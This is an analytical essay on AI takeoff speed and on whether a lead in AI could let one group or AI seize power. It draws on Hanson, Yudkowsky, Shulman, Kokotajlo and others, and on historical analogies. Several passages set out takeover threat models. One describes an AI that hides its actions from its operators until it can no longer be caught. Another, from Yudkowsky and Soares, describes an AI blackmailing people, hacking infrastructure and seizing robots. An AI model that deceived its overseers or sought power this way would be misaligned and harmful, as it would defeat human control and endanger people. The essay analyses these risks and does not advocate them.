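Hanson had already made a prediction about this in 2008. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, expected the first successful project to make emulations hugely cheaper to run at first, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find. Shulman replied with a simple equation for what happens when the emulations do the research themselves:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

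Here *s* is the stock of knowledge about emulation design, counted in years of research work, *h* is the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Better designs need less computing, so *e* rises with *s*. The size of the workforce is *h* times *e*, and it determines how fast knowledge grows. Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run.

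The result depends on how much each gain in knowledge increases *e*. Suppose *e* equals *s* to the power *k*. If *k* is 1, doubling the project's knowledge doubles the number of researchers it can run. The same doubling multiplies that number by about 1.4 if *k* is 0.5, and by about 2.8 if *k* is 1.5.

Each doubling of *s* takes 2^(1−*k*) times as long as the one before it. This is because the project has twice as much to learn as last time, with 2^*k* times as many researchers. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

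| *k* | Length of successive doublings, in months | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | no limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | no limit |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | about 41 months |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 months. No real project can do that, so *k* must fall at some point. Suppose *k* is 1.5 for four doublings and then drops to 0.5. The doublings then take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 4.2, 6, 8.5 and 12 months. Progress is fastest in the middle and then returns to its original pace. Even though the explosion stops, the project's knowledge grows 256-fold in just over five years.

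Shulman thought improvement would slow to a crawl with too little hardware and explode with ten times more. In this version of the equation, ten times the hardware makes every doubling take a tenth as long, but it doesn't change whether each doubling takes longer or shorter than the last. If *k* is 0.5, the doublings take 1.2 months, then 1.7, then 2.4. Still, the project gets through seven doublings in 30 months, which would take 25 years on the original hardware. So a government that took over a country's server farms could cause a large burst of progress even if *k* were too low for an explosion.

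Shulman also suggested that a private firm could pay for the hardware by having its emulations write music, books and games, and selling these online without saying who had made them.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that being good at making emulations brings in wealth, but anyone with wealth can invest in research. A firm that uses its own emulations also gives up the income from renting them out. Shulman replied that a firm with sole knowledge of a cheap design would get far more research for each dollar than its rivals could. He thought selling the emulations would probably leak the design, so even a firm that cared only about profit might wait to sell them. Yudkowsky joked that a sufficiently slow takeoff is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity. The faster the design spreads, the stronger Hanson's argument is relative to Shulman's.

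### What would slow the loop down

Yudkowsky once asked what would happen to progress in computer chips if the engineers thought a million times faster. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If transistor density normally doubled every 18 months, and thinking were all it took, it would double every 47 seconds. It would really take much longer, because someone still has to build factories and test chips, and the steps that haven't sped up would limit the pace.

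Computing power for experiments may be the most important of these other inputs. AI researchers train trial models to find out which ideas work. By one estimate, such work used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its products used only 10%. A million automated researchers with the same chips could plan their experiments better, but they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

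In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaces computing power easily, so more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating without more chips. In their other model, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the leading AI systems, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data and did not settle which model is right.

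Reliance on people can also slow the loop, if AI does most of a research project but lacks the judgment to choose a good question. A lack of data can slow it too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how limits like these could turn an explosion into a "growth spurt". Suppose that training an AI takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing. If AI researchers cut the computing for one step a thousandfold but can't improve the other, the total falls only from 100 units to just over 50. Similarly, a process that is already 50% efficient can improve at most twofold, whoever works on it.

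They also consider acceleration in only some abilities. AI might improve very rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, but slowly at running a business or negotiating. This could matter a lot for conflict, because a state might gain extraordinary hacking abilities within months without being able to build ships or feed an army any faster.

Economic growth can loosen some of these limits. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower because it depends on construction and investment. So the chips available at the start of a takeoff will largely determine how far it goes in the first few months.

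### Estimates of the feedback

Economists have recently begun to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Most earlier models, including those of Forethought's Tom Davidson and his co-authors, treat research effort as a single quantity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, did the same for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives less than a year after an AI that can outperform the best human programmers.

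Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in such models, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separately measures capability, which is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much of that work it gets done with each unit of computing power.

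AI efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the project has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates how many times each one doubles when total research doubles. An explosion requires both to double more than once.

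He measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and for the leading models it has doubled every four to seven months. From it he estimates that capability doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. He estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from these ranges, 49% of the simulations produced an explosion.

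The lower of the two numbers plays the same role as *k* in Shulman's equation, so it also shows how fast an explosion would be. The table below again starts with a doubling time of 12 months and assumes that efficiency is the tighter limit.

| Return to research on efficiency | Length of successive doublings, in months | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low end) | 12, 18, 26 … | no limit |
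| 1.07 (central estimate) | 12, 11.4, 10.9 … | about 21 years |
| 2.52 (high end) | 12, 4.2, 1.5 … | about 18 months |

The central case is technically an explosion, but for several years hardly anyone could distinguish it from steady growth. If the first doubling took three months instead of 12, the total would still be about five years. A takeoff within months would require either a very fast start or a return well above the central estimate. All these totals may be too short, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the limits on computing for experiments and training.

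Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable result by a different route. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models. The loop has three links, and progress accelerates by itself if their strengths multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which they take to be 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year;
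- the effect of better algorithms on ability, for which they use 6.5;
- the effect of ability on research, meaning how much more productive AI research becomes when the index rises by one point.

The last effect therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that this effect has been about 9% since AI systems that can write code by themselves appeared. By that estimate, the loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though it seems to be getting stronger.

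They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but they also mention a 2026 estimate of ten times. Using the higher estimate would reverse this result. If research spending still only tripled, the required effect would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The calculation could also overstate the loop's strength if research inputs are growing much faster than threefold, because each unit of them would then be producing less than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli likewise found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. In the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

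The evidence that AI is helping researchers is stronger than the evidence that it is making progress accelerate by itself. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about four times. Recent models generally outperform humans who have 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they fail most complex debugging problems. Engineers who work four times as fast will not produce the next model four times as soon if experiments take as long as before.

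### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff assumes that any acceleration in progress will show up first in the economy, which may not happen. The test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and a valuable AI that is mediocre at improving AI before one that is excellent at it. But he is less certain than his role in the debate suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

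Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speed in an online chat that began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as economic growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, with no period of spectacular growth first.

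He agreed that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their first aeroplane. He also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, implying that none did.

His most important example for a conflict with AI is about concealment. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It would probably get caught if it acted against them, so it doesn't. A slightly better AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason to wait, so a small improvement in ability completely changes its behaviour. This can happen without a jump in ability or recursive self-improvement, so evidence that AI progress is smooth can't rule it out. But the AI must already have a motive to act against its operators and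 must judge its own chances correctly.

Yudkowsky also thought that rules and institutions would keep AI's benefits from showing up in economic statistics. He noted that scientists could design a Covid vaccine in a day during the pandemic and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help.

So far, some evidence supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Yudkowsky expected this kind of delay between AI gaining abilities and the economy using them. But AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, which fits Christiano's argument about the value of imperfect AI.

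The test can prove only Yudkowsky's forecast wrong in advance, which would happen if world output doubled in four years while people were still in charge. Continued growth at the normal rate would fit his view, but it would also fit a future in which AI never transforms anything. Even Hanson's economic history does not clearly pass the test, because in his more gradual version, output starts doubling every year within about three years of the first clear change. That leaves barely enough time for a four-year doubling beforehand.

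### How long institutions take to act

Institutions usually need years to respond to something new. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from a proposal in April 2021 to a law in force in August 2024, and many of its rules applied only later. In May 1998 the American government sued Microsoft over its monopoly, and the appeals court did not rule until June 2001. Armies can move faster. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition took five and a half months to assemble its forces and begin bombing.

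With *k* at 1.5, Shulman's equation gives 41 months for all the doublings. A legislature as fast as the European Union's would have to start work on the first day to finish in that time. It would probably wait for evidence that progress was accelerating, and the earliest clear sign, a second doubling shorter than the first, would come after about 20 months, roughly halfway through.

At the high end of Tadepalli's range, the same sign would leave about two months, less time than the coalition needed to get its forces to the Gulf. At his central estimate, it would leave 19 years, enough for legislators to pass several laws and correct their mistakes, if they could detect that a doubling had become 5% shorter.

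In Yudkowsky's scenario, there might be no sign of danger, and even if people saw the danger, they might not act. He pointed out that in 2021, once rich countries had most of the vaccine doses they wanted, governments were not rushing to build more vaccine factories, although the pandemic was not over.

Some institutions can respond within minutes, but only because they prepared beforehand. Grace notes that early intercontinental missiles could deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, down from about 14 hours. No government could debate its response in that time, so the nuclear powers decided in advance who could order a launch and trained crews to carry it out.

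## Could a lead in AI let one group overpower everyone else?

To take over the world, a group would need more than fast growth in its AI's abilities. It would have to stay well ahead of its rivals while its AI improved, and then use the AI to gain control over people, money and weapons. A rival might catch up by copying its methods. Even if the group stayed ahead, it might fail if it had no army, few allies and a power supply that the police could cut off.

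### Why Engelbart's team did not take over

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool plans to sell almost nothing, keep its main improvements secret and use each one to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as investors, that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

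He thought the closest real example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and then led a skilled team that spent years doing so. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hardly anyone else understood so early what computers could do. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

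Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and that these usually come from a large community of makers and users. He doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak to be a fair test. In his post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, he argued that human brains still did nearly all the work of designing the tools, and that a mouse doesn't improve the brain that designed it, whereas an AI that designs a better AI does improve the designer. This is a good reply to the Engelbart example, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson's point about small insights. If an AI also needs thousands of small insights, it can pull ahead only by finding most of them itself, or by using everyone else's while hiding its own.

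### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson then listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, whether they are making lawnmowers or AIs. These are the most important ones for AI, with an example of each:

| Factor | Effect on the gap | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage: past wins help a competitor win again | Widens it | The best AI does the research for its own successor |
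| Lumpy design: a few crucial choices determine quality | Widens it | One secret training method makes a model far better |
| A resource that is cheap to seize and defend | Widens it | An AI takes over poorly protected computers and keeps other AIs out |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Widens it | A government stops chip makers from selling to a rival country |
| Information leaks | Narrows it | An engineer joins a competitor and brings ideas along |
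| Shared standards | Narrows it | Rivals build similar models, so one can use another's tricks |
| Interdependence | Narrows it | The leader's chip supplier also sells to everyone else |
| Anti-trust action | Narrows it | A regulator stops the leader from buying its rivals |

If a hundred laboratories compete instead of three, the best one will probably be further above the average but closer to the runner-up.

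Based on history, Hanson thought the gap between a leader and its rivals was more likely to be narrow than wide. All living things share one form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought the main reason was that people can copy one another's methods far more easily than early organisms could.

Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered and suggested others. He considered the most important to be how quickly a competitor's output helps it improve itself. He also thought competitors share more when they have similar values and expect steady rewards, and less when they are racing for a single enormous prize. Two AI projects that feared each other's goals would have much more reason to hide their results than Engelbart had to hide the mouse from fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he didn't see why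 AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

Hanson gave the factors no weights, so nobody can use the list to calculate who will win. Leaks and cumulative advantage work against each other, and the speed of progress determines how much a leak hurts the leader.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. The table shows how many times more capable the leader's AI is than the rival's, and how that changes if leaks cut the lead to one month.

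| Ability doubles every | Advantage with a six-month lead | Advantage with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

A six-month lead in AI matters little if AI ability doubles every two years. Customers might prefer the leader's product, but rivals' AI could do nearly everything the leader's could. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable as its rivals', which could be the difference between one good hacker and a large team. But a spy who cut the lead to one month would leave the leader's AI only twice as capable.

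Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could get a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were only 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. To judge how large a lead would be enough, he borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. This is an amateur's guess and can't be tested, but the aircraft of 1939 would plausibly have defeated the biplanes of 30 years before.

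He then explained how one project could get so far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use the ideas everyone publishes as well as the ones it keeps secret. He expected AI companies to "go quiet" as progress sped up, living on money from investors or governments instead of selling their discoveries. Spies and careless employees would still leak some of them, but he didn't think leaks would become 10 or 100 times faster along with the technology, because people and offices would be much the same as now.

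In his example, a leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but by his own assumption they would equal only 5 to 50 years. He thought a 30-year advantage would be sufficient, and for six months to equal that much, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

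The mistake Kokotajlo later found is more serious because it means the lead probably wouldn't stay at six months. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compared two projects to cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, which stands for public research, provides most of the push for both cars, the distance still grows a little but the time gap shrinks.

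For example, suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is a year behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, mostly because of published research, the rival gains 100 ideas in about five weeks. The leader would then need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. This correction weakens the argument most when progress is widely shared, and hardly applies to a project that does most of the important research itself.

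Rivals might also unite against a leader and stop sharing their work with it. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so it is harder to pool than trade. He added that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. That is true by definition, but success by a coalition of most of the world would be very different from a takeover by one company's AI. Christiano, who had argued against the original post, accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and easily win a war, but he doubted that a corporation could do the same.

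### How large leads are now

Measurements of released models suggest that leads in AI are short. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026 they were still some months behind. If ability doubled every six months, a three-month lead would make the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's.

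American companies now rely on many of these models. In a report covered by the cybersecurity news site The Record (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026), the Republican chairs of two congressional committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the firms that had adopted Chinese models. The chairs saw this as a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. This adoption also means that much of the world's AI is already on computers that no leading laboratory controls, and a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

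Some abilities still advance in jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. That jump is tiny next to the century-long ones Grace counted in other technologies, but it could still matter, because an attacker who can exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them may need only a few weeks.

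A model can be seven months ahead of trend without being seven months ahead of its rivals. If a competitor released an equally good model a month later, that model would be six months ahead of trend, and the first developer's lead would be only one month.

None of these measurements can show how good unreleased models are. Suppose a leading laboratory waits six months before releasing a model, while an open-weight developer releases its own at once. If the public models appear to be three months apart, the real gap is nine months. The delay could also grow when a lead becomes dangerous, since Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to disclose less at that point. Short public gaps are therefore good evidence that knowledge has spread quickly so far, but they give little reason to expect that to continue during a takeoff.

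### How an AI might gain power

Yudkowsky and Soares think a much more capable AI would find a way to win even if it began with very little. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how, in their book, an AI might first pay or blackmail people to act for it, then break into the systems that control critical infrastructure, and finally take over robots and other machinery. It could get the money online. An AI with an account on the social network X asked its followers for funds to rent a server, and later held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

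They argue that even an AI as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would have an advantage, because it could think faster, work all day and copy itself almost instantly. They compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. People can predict that Stockfish will beat any human, even though they can't predict its moves.

In chess, though, both players start with the same pieces. A strong program might beat a beginner after giving up its queen, but no program can win with only a king. So it matters what an AI controls when the conflict starts, and how much it can gain before its opponents notice.

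Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to use technology that people had not thought possible. "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns", they write. Quirk quotes the line in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, from a chapter he found strong. The comparison holds only if one side is far ahead of the other, and Clara Collier objects in *More Was Possible* that the book gives almost no argument for a takeoff that would create such a gap. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend hardly any time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

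A lead in AI could let one group overpower everyone else if an AI needs only a modest advantage to do so. Kokotajlo has argued at length that a modest advantage would be enough, using the Spanish conquest of Mexico as an example.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and brought down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and seized ports around the Indian Ocean from richer opponents who sometimes had more cannon.

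Kokotajlo (2020) chose these cases to answer people who thought an AI could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. The three commanders had better ships or weapons than their enemies, but nothing like a superweapon. They knew little about the places they attacked, and they fought one another. Cortés was in Mexico illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo thought they won because they combined a modest advantage in technology with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.

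In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that a takeover means getting people to obey you, partly by winning battles and partly by becoming the ruler whom everyone expects everyone else to accept. A conqueror doesn't need to defeat all his enemies at once, because each victory brings allies who can help win the next.

An AI could do something similar by advising one human faction in its fight against another. The faction with the better adviser might win, but by then its members might depend on the AI so much that the AI would be the real ruler. Kokotajlo suggested that better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough, without nanotechnology. He also proposed a rifle that fires only when its camera shows that the bullet will hit.

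Historians support part of this account. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviewed eight recent books on the conquests. He thinks it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge Indigenous armies, because Indigenous armies much larger than the Spanish force fought beside them. In Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, so around 99% of the army was local.

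These allies had their own reasons to fight. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had long resisted the Aztecs before they joined the Spaniards. This supports Kokotajlo's view of conquest as diplomacy, but it also suggests that a huge alliance conquered the empire, not a small force, and that a small foreign group ended up in charge of the alliance.

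Cortés's alliances could be the more worrying precedent for AI. His allies lost their independence because they misjudged what he would do after they won, when the Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed. This could have happened even if the allies had judged his military strength correctly. A government that used a misaligned AI to defeat a rival could likewise misjudge what the AI would do after the victory.

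Guns mattered less in these conquests than Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison suggests. Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, so the soldiers fought mostly with swords. Many even swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. According to another history in Dyck's review, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

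The evidence that the Spaniards were more cunning is also mixed. According to HistoryNet, Cortés mistook an army of mostly Maya conscripts for a professional force, underestimated the Aztecs and overestimated his first allies, the Totonacs. He found this out when a small party of trained Tlaxcalan soldiers fought back. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, the defenders won several battles and displayed the heads of fifty Spaniards on a rack. The Spaniards built a catapult that did not work, according to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*.

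Kokotajlo anticipated this objection, and replied that if the conquerors were no more cunning than their enemies, it must be even easier for a small group to take over. But the conquerors might also have been lucky, in which case the failures matter as much as the successes. Pedro de Alvarado tried to seize the north of the Inca empire in 1534, lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes, and found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

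The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease helped the conquistadors win. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook account, treats smallpox as no less important to Cortés's victory than weapons and strategy. An epidemic had also struck the Incas before Pizarro arrived, and they were in the middle of a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he had expected to find that disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war.

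Even if he is right, the civil war was rare luck for an invader. Afonso's campaign is better evidence, because no epidemic helped him. But he wanted to control trade, not to rule the empires he fought, and he had less success even at that than Kokotajlo believed. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, and merchants kept carrying spices through the Red Sea.

The conquests also took much longer than the sudden view of AI would suggest. Tenochtitlan fell two years after Cortés landed. In Peru, Pizarro captured the emperor within months, but the Incas rebelled, destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and held out in the mountains until 1572. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped the Spaniards, then rose against them twice. An AI might move faster, and would begin with far more knowledge of human society than Cortés had of Mexico. But the wars and broken alliances of these conquests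 fit the familiar view of conflict, except that the side with the initial advantage ended up with nearly everything.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to conquer its rivals. This is perhaps the closest a modern state has come to having a decisive weapon to itself, which makes it an important case for anyone who thinks a large technological lead naturally results in world domination.

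One reason is that the lead was less useful than it looked. An atomic bomb was thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of ordinary explosive, but the United States had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, and few of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

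The American public also wanted to bring its soldiers home. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, too few to occupy a country as large as the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body if other countries accepted inspections, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Harry Truman supplied the city by air instead of threatening to destroy Moscow. Some Americans argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but they did not persuade Truman.

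American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet spies had described in detail. Kokotajlo cites this spying as evidence that leaks are slow, since the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its bomb. Hanson could reply that a country that had just lost more than 20 million people caught up years before the United States expected.

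The monopoly is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate that a state would need to be about 30 years ahead in general, since the United States was four years ahead in one weapon. But it suggests that estimates of the power of an AI lead should account for what else the leader would need. For example, a country whose AI could break into any computer would still need a way to stop its enemy's submarines from firing.

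An AI might avoid some of the limits that held the United States back. Each atomic bomb required scarce plutonium, but a program can be copied in seconds, as long as there are chips to run it on. Robots might one day do the work of an occupying army. And a misaligned AI would not be restrained by voters who wanted peace or a president who shrank from killing millions. The American example is therefore more reassuring about governments that lead in AI than about AIs that escape their control. Even for governments, it is a single case, involving a democracy that had just finished a world war.

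### How quickly ability becomes power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that it usually takes decades to turn an invention into power over the world. They separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a better method, companies build products with it, some people begin to use the products, and eventually organisations change how they work. A breakthrough in the first stage doesn't speed up the last one.

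Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings around many small motors and retrain their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill and regulators demand evidence of safety.

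They also distinguish an AI's ability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. An excellent AI that can only suggest trades has less power than a mediocre one with access to a bank's money. On this view, people can prevent a takeover without first solving how to give AI good goals, by limiting what each system can access, watching what it does and keeping humans in charge of important decisions. An AI that wanted power would first have to prove itself in many less important jobs, where its owners could catch it misbehaving.

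The best reply is that most of these delays affect people who need permission or cooperation. A hospital can't use an AI doctor until regulators approve it and patients trust it, but a hacker needs neither. An AI developer can also use a new model for its own research the day training finishes. If a takeover depends mainly on research and hacking, it could begin while most hospitals and factories are still deciding which AI to buy.

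Electricity is also an imperfect comparison because, unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could write the software, train the staff and draw up the plans for its own adoption. Governments can also move quickly when they feel threatened. During the Second World War, the United States went from a small research programme to a working atomic bomb in less than four years. Zvi explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI could do most kinds of work, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much computing it had to run AI. A government that understood this would have a strong motive not to wait 40 years.

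But breaking into a country's systems is easier than ruling the country. Somebody who shut down its power stations would cause terrible harm, but would then face an angry population and whatever armed forces still worked. To rule, the attacker would need people or robots to carry out orders, and these take time to recruit or build. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here, and the conquest of Peru supports it, since the Spaniards needed decades to control the country after Pizarro captured its emperor in an afternoon.

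An AI that only wanted to remove humans as an obstacle would not need to govern them, so these delays would protect people less. To survive for long afterwards, it would still need to keep its chips and power stations running without human workers. How soon machines could do that work depends on robots and factories as well as intelligence, and a project 64 times better at software might have almost no lead in building them.

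## Would states go to war over who gets advanced AI first?

A state that expects AI to give a rival overwhelming power might attack before the rival can get it. A war that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war. Hanson warned in 2008 that people who believe they are in a total war can bring one about, and a government's mistaken fear of a rival's AI could have the same effect. Political scientists' theory of when a preventive war makes sense begins with why rational governments ever fight.

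### Why war is a puzzle

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that war is hard to explain because it destroys things that both sides want. If two governments agree about who would probably win, they can divide whatever is in dispute according to that expectation and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. A theory of war therefore has to explain why the two sides didn't make that deal.

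Suppose countries A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of the prize. The winner takes the rest. On average, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. So A will accept any settlement that gives it more than *p*(1 − *d*), and B will accept any that leaves A with less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, war is worth 0.4 to each country. A accepts any settlement that gives it more than 0.4, and B accepts any that gives A less than 0.6. The bargaining range between those two limits is always as wide as *d*, the share of the prize that war destroys, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

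The range exists even when one side is much stronger. If A has a 90% chance of winning, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. Any deal in that range is bad for B, but better than fighting. A country whose rival had a decisive strategic advantage might therefore give in without fighting, which would be a sudden takeover but not a war.

### Secrets about strength

There may be no deal both sides would accept if they disagree about who would win. If each country in the even match thinks its own chance is 65%, each demands at least 0.52 of the prize, and no division gives both that much. If each thinks its chance is 60%, each demands only 0.48, and they can still settle.

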